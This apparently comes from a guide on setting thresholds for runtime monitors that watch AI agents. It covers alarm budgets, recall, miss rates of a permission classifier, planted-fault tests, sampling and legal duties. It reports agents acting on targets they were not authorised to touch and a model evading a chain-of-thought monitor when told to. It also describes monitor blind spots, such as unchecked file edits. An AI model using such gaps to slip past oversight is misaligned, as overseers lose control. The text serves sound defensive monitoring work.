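| False-positive rate | 0.075% (95% interval 0.064% to 0.086%): 300 false alarms on 400,000 harmless actions, 17 August to 13 September |
| Recall | 88% (83% to 92%): 176 of 200 known harmful actions |
| Alarms within the delay limit | 87% (76% to 93%): 52 of 60 replayed cases |
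| Expected load | 750 false and 88 correct alarms a day, so precision is about 10% |
| Known blind spots | Credential searches (12 of 20 caught); sessions not in English (untested); harm spread over several sessions |
| Rejected: 0.1% false-positive rate | Recall of 90%, but about 1,090 alarms a day |
| Rejected: 0.33% false-positive rate | Recall of 95%, but about 3,400 alarms a day |
| Rejected: adaptive threshold | Attackers could raise it by triggering alarms |
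| Approval | Head of security, 15 September 2026; expires after six months |

The interval for the false-positive rate accounts for clustering of actions within sessions. The 400,000 actions came from 56,000 sessions, and with a within-session correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much information as 248,000 independent actions. The upper end of the interval is about the highest rate the budget allows, so the owner can be fairly confident that the reviewers will be able to keep up.

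The rejected alternatives include the 0.33% rate, which the budget rules out even though it would be the cheapest at $5 for a false alarm and $5,000 for a miss. The platform would save more than $20,000 a day by hiring enough reviewers to use it. In the delay row, about one alarm in eight comes too late, and someone has to accept or fix that.

### Comparing monitors at the same false-alarm rate

To compare monitors fairly, the owner first chooses a false-positive rate that the budget allows and sets each monitor's threshold to produce that rate on the same harmless data. The owner then compares the monitors' recall and delay on the same harmful cases.

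*Cross-Evidence Authorization State Learning for Runtime Detection of Broken Object-Level Authorization* (2026) shows why the first step matters. Its detector looks for web requests that reach data the user has no right to see. It caught every such request in the test and had the highest F1 score of seven methods, but its false-positive rate was 33.65%, which would mean about 336,000 false alarms a day on the assumed platform. One baseline had lower recall but fewer false positives and better precision. That baseline gives only yes-or-no answers, so it has no threshold to adjust. A fair test would raise the new detector's threshold until the two false-positive rates matched, and then compare recall.

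A comparison also has to test every defence on the same cases. *Ajar* (2026), a comparison of defences for AI agents, could test Claude Code's auto mode only on tool calls that its model issued, so auto mode's score covers fewer cases than the others. If the missing cases were unusually hard or easy, the ranking could be wrong.

Cases where a monitor gives no valid answer should stay in the count. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) ran every guardrail it compared on the same 160 inputs and kept failed outputs in the denominator. One guardrail gave invalid answers on 67 inputs. If it had been right on 80 of the other 93, its accuracy would have been 50% with the failures included and 86% without them.

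Using the same cases also makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose monitor A catches 140 of 200 harmful actions and monitor B catches 150. On two separate sets of 200, a gap of this size could easily be chance. On a shared set, the owner can ignore the cases where the monitors agree. Suppose B caught 13 that A missed, and A caught only 3 that B missed. Equally good monitors would produce a split at least that uneven about 2% of the time.

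### Five miss rates for auto mode

A monitor's error rate can vary greatly from one set of cases to another. In five tests reported in 2026, auto mode's miss rate ranged from 6% to 81%. The highest rate comes from an independent stress test, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), and the other four come from Anthropic.

| Cases | Harmful actions | Miss rate | False-positive rate |
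|---|---|---|---|
| Generated data thefts | 1,000 | 5.7% | 0.4%, on separate real traffic |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | – | 7% | – |
| Dangerous commands shown to paid testers | 1,053 | 11% | – |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | 17% | 0.4%, on separate real traffic |
| Ambiguous requests in the stress test | 142 | 81.0% | 19.8% |

A dash means that Anthropic gives no figure. The tests also took place at different times, and Anthropic changed the classifier in between.

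The 7% comes from a retest. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded, Anthropic improved the classifier, and Apollo tested it again on attacks Anthropic had never seen. Anthropic reports that the improved classifier caught about half of the unseen attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had caught. Across the shared and unseen attacks together, misses fell from 12% to 7%. If the unseen attacks also started at 12%, their miss rate would have fallen to about 7.8%, so the improvement was probably not limited to attacks Anthropic had studied. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes the project but gives no miss rates. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

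In the stress test, Ji and colleagues gave an agent 128 ordinary requests, such as deleting old code branches or cancelling jobs on a shared cluster. The requests varied in how clearly they named the target. Each authorised target was next to similar ones that the agent was supposed to leave alone, for example because they belonged to another user. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, 142 of them unsafe and 111 safe. Auto mode allowed 115 of the unsafe actions (81.0%, 95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%) and blocked 22 of the safe ones (19.8%).

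These cases are hard for auto mode because its classifier doesn't receive the output of the agent's commands, so it often can't determine who owns a job. Anthropic accepts this limitation because hiding the output protects the classifier from planted instructions.

The labels also differ. A person had objected to each of Anthropic's 52 overeager actions. In the stress test, a fixed rule listed the authorised targets for each request, and any action on another target counted as unsafe, whether or not a user would have minded. A language model applied the rule to each action, and a human who checked 50 of its labels agreed with 44.

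Ji and colleagues calculate that changing the six disputed labels would move the miss rate by less than 1.5 percentage points. But if labels were disputed at the same rate across all 253 actions, about 30 would be in dispute. Even if all 30 were recorded as misses but should have counted as safe, the miss rate would still be 76%.

Coverage also differs, because 93 of the 253 actions were file edits inside the project, which skip the classifier. Of those 93 edits, 51 were unsafe, many because the agent couldn't find the command-line tool it expected and instead edited the file that recorded the system's state. The classifier's own error rates come from the 160 actions it did check, where it missed 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. The figures for all 253 actions describe what a user would experience on these tasks.

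The error rates also depend on the mix of tasks. Clearing out stored files accounted for 78 of the 115 misses, and without that task the miss rate would be 64%. Restarting services produced 13 of the 22 false positives, partly because the agent retried blocked commands and each retry counted as a new action. In low-risk environments, the classifier missed 88.1% of unsafe actions and blocked 9.2% of safe ones, while in high-risk environments it missed 74.7% and blocked 34.8%.

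Ji and colleagues say that their rates are not directly comparable with Anthropic's 17%, and the two results don't contradict each other. To use both results, an owner would need to know how common each kind of case is. If 80 of the platform's 100 daily harmful actions resembled Anthropic's overeager cases and 20 resembled the stress test, auto mode would catch about 66 of the 80 and 4 of the 20, for a recall of 70%. If the proportions were reversed, recall would be 32%.

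### Planting known faults

Recall can fall after deployment without any visible sign, because nobody sees the misses. An owner can measure it by planting known faults:

1. Choose recorded harmful actions of each important type.
2. Send them to the monitor as if they were live, but make sure that they cannot run.
3. Don't tell the reviewers which alarms are tests.
4. Record whether each one triggered an alarm, when the alarm came, and when the response finished.
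5. Remove the planted cases from the ordinary alarm statistics.

In its study of 1,053 testers, Anthropic made the second step safe by changing only the text of a permission prompt. Approving the prompt therefore never ran the dangerous command.

Suppose the owner of the platform's monitor plants 25 faults a week and investigates if the monitor misses six or more. If recall is still 90%, chance alone will trigger an investigation in about 3% of weeks, or between one and two times a year. If recall has fallen to 70%, the owner will investigate in about 81% of weeks. A single week gives only a rough estimate of recall, but if the monitor catches 90 of 100 planted faults, the 95% interval for recall is 83% to 94%.

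Planted faults also test how quickly people respond to an alarm, which is part of the delay. If the owner plants some at night and at weekends, the records will show whether anyone responds in time.

A planted fault has to look like something the agent chose to do. When *Ajar* put its test instruction in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call, presumably because the user seemed to have asked for it. *Ajar* had to place the instruction elsewhere to get a meaningful verdict.

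A test attack also has to reach the monitor. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whether attackers' instructions could mislead the agent itself. None of 720 attempts succeeded against recent Claude models with auto mode on. With auto mode off, only 0.09% succeeded on average, so the agents resisted nearly all the attacks without its help. The result is good news for users but provides almost no evidence about the monitor's recall.

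The main weakness of planted faults is that the owner has to think of them. A monitor may catch all the familiar types of fault and still miss a new one, so the owner also needs to look for faults it missed in real traffic.

### Sampling actions that raised no alarm

With 90% recall, the platform's monitor misses 10 harmful actions a day among about 998,900 that raise no alarm, or roughly one in 100,000. If reviewers read 1,000 of these actions at random every day, they would find one miss about every 100 days. Even if the monitor caught nothing, only one in 10,000 unflagged actions would be harmful, and the same reviewers would find one every ten days.

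Finding no misses in a sample is also weak evidence that misses are rare. If a random sample of 1,000 unflagged actions contains no misses, we can be 95% confident that at most about 0.3% of unflagged actions are harmful, which would still allow about 3,000 misses a day.

Sampling by score works much better because most misses score just below the threshold. The table uses the specimen's bell-curve model with the threshold at 3.09, where recall is 90%.

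| Score | Unflagged actions a day | Misses a day | Actions per miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 to 3.09 | 5,200 | 7.0 | 750 |
| 2 to 2.5 | 16,500 | 2.2 | 7,600 |
| Below 2 | 977,000 | 0.9 | 1.1 million |

Suppose reviewers can read 100 unflagged actions a day, or 3,000 a month. A random sample of that many would contain 0.03 misses on average. If they instead took 2,400 from the top band and 300 from each of the other two, they would expect to find about three misses.

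To estimate total misses from the sample, the owner weights each miss found by the number of actions it represents. The top band contains about 156,000 actions a month, so each of the 2,400 sampled actions represents about 65. If three of them were misses, the estimate would be about 196 misses a month, or 6.5 a day. The 95% interval is wide, from about 1 to 19 a day, but the estimate would still reveal a serious fall in recall.

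*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) studies a refinement that also favours the items most likely to be errors when sampling within each band. It proves that, under mild conditions, this gives a more accurate estimate from the same number of labels than either bands or targeted sampling alone.

Sampling by score can't rule out harm that the monitor scores as completely normal. With only 300 reviews in the bottom band, one miss would represent almost 98,000 actions and raise the estimate by more than 3,000 misses a day. The owner should respond to such a miss by investigating that type of action, not by relying on the estimate. The owner can also look for low-scoring misses by sampling on a different monitor's score, reading more of the actions that could do serious damage, and tracing user complaints back to the log.

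### When to recalibrate and who should approve it

Some changes make the old calibration data out of date immediately, while others are only a reason to look for a cause.

| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| New agent model, prompt or tools | Recalibrate on the new version before full release |
| New monitor version or token limit | Recalibrate and repeat the planted-fault test |
| Fewer than 650 or more than 1,050 alarms a day, two days in a row | Read a sample of alarms, then decide |
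| Six or more misses among 25 planted faults | Find which types the monitor missed, then decide |
| A new type of harm | Measure recall on examples of it |
| Fewer reviewers or a slower response | Recalculate the review budget and delay limit |
| Six months since the last approval | Repeat the whole justification |

For similar reasons, Apollo Research expects to repeat its tests of monitors when a developer releases a new monitor version or the risk from the monitored models rises.

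The owner shouldn't recalibrate just because the number of alarms has changed. Suppose alarms on the specimen's monitor rise from about 840 to 1,500 a day. If the cause is a harmless change in traffic, only 88 of the 1,500 will be correct, so a reviewer who reads 100 alarms will find about 6 correct ones. If the cause is an attack, about half will be correct. Raising the threshold would be reasonable in the first case, but in the second it would hide part of the attack.

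A drift detector that triggers recalibration needs its own limit on false alarms. In Singh's simulation, a team that used the population stability index with the smallest batches and recalibrated after every alarm would have done so needlessly every day.

Someone who would be accountable for a missed attack should approve the threshold. That person should consult the reviewers, who know best how many alarms they can handle, but should make the final decision because reviewers have an incentive to raise the threshold. It is reasonable to let an on-call engineer lower the threshold if the extra alarms fit within the alarm budget. Raising it lowers recall, so an emergency increase should expire after a day or two unless the approver confirms it.

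The monitored agent must not be able to change the threshold. Auto mode's default rules block attempts by agents to modify their own permission settings.

### What developers disclose about their monitors

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a monitor for misaligned behaviour that covers all of the model's tool use, inside and outside the company. For internal use, the monitor pages people who can stop the work. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before it acts. Astra also evaded monitoring in some tests where OpenAI instructed it to do so.

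The news site Forkast reports that when Astra was prompted to evade a monitor that reads only the chain of thought, the monitor's recall fell below 11%. This figure is second-hand and comes from an adversarial test, so it is not an estimate of recall in ordinary use.

Alarm counts are hard to interpret when recall changes. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra could have misbehaved half as often, or it could have misbehaved just as often while the monitor's recall fell by half. The flag count alone can't distinguish between these explanations, but OpenAI has other evidence that Astra is better aligned, including tests of whether it respects security boundaries.

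Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports that monitoring found certain unwanted behaviour, aimed at completing the user's task, in fewer than 0.01% of completions. If the monitor caught only half of such cases, the true rate could be close to 0.02%.

Anthropic's first results for auto mode are more useful to someone choosing a threshold, because they give both error rates, the number of cases behind each, and where the cases came from. They don't include detection delay. Precision depends on the base rate, which each user has to estimate.

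### Legal duties and industry standards

The EU AI Act imposes monitoring duties mainly on high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, education and critical infrastructure. Whether the platform's agents count as high-risk depends largely on their intended use. Once the rules apply to a system, its provider must follow a written plan for collecting and analysing performance data throughout the system's lifetime (Article 72). The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it. The organisation deploying the system must monitor it according to those instructions and keep its automatic logs for at least six months (Article 26).

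Providers must also report serious incidents, usually within 15 days of becoming aware of them and sooner in the most serious cases (Article 73). The 15 days start only when the provider learns of the incident, so a slow monitor can delay a report without the provider missing the deadline.

The Act does not set a required recall, false-positive rate or detection delay for runtime monitors. It also does not require matched comparisons, planted faults or sampling by score, but these methods are recommended practice and can supply the performance data that a monitoring plan needs.

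ISA-18.2, an American standard for alarm systems in plants such as refineries, is more relevant to setting a threshold. It is voluntary unless a regulator or a contract requires it. A plant that follows it records, for each alarm, what happens if nobody responds, what the operator should do and how much time the operator has. The plant must also have a procedure for authorising changes to alarm limits and measure its alarm rates regularly.

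Under the standard's suggested targets, about 6 alarms an hour is acceptable for one operator and about 12 is the most an operator can manage. At five minutes an alarm, each of the platform's reviewers would handle 12 an hour. A full-time reviewer may be able to sustain that rate because, unlike a plant operator, they don't have to run a process at the same time. The planted faults would show whether reviewers start to miss correct alarms late in a shift.
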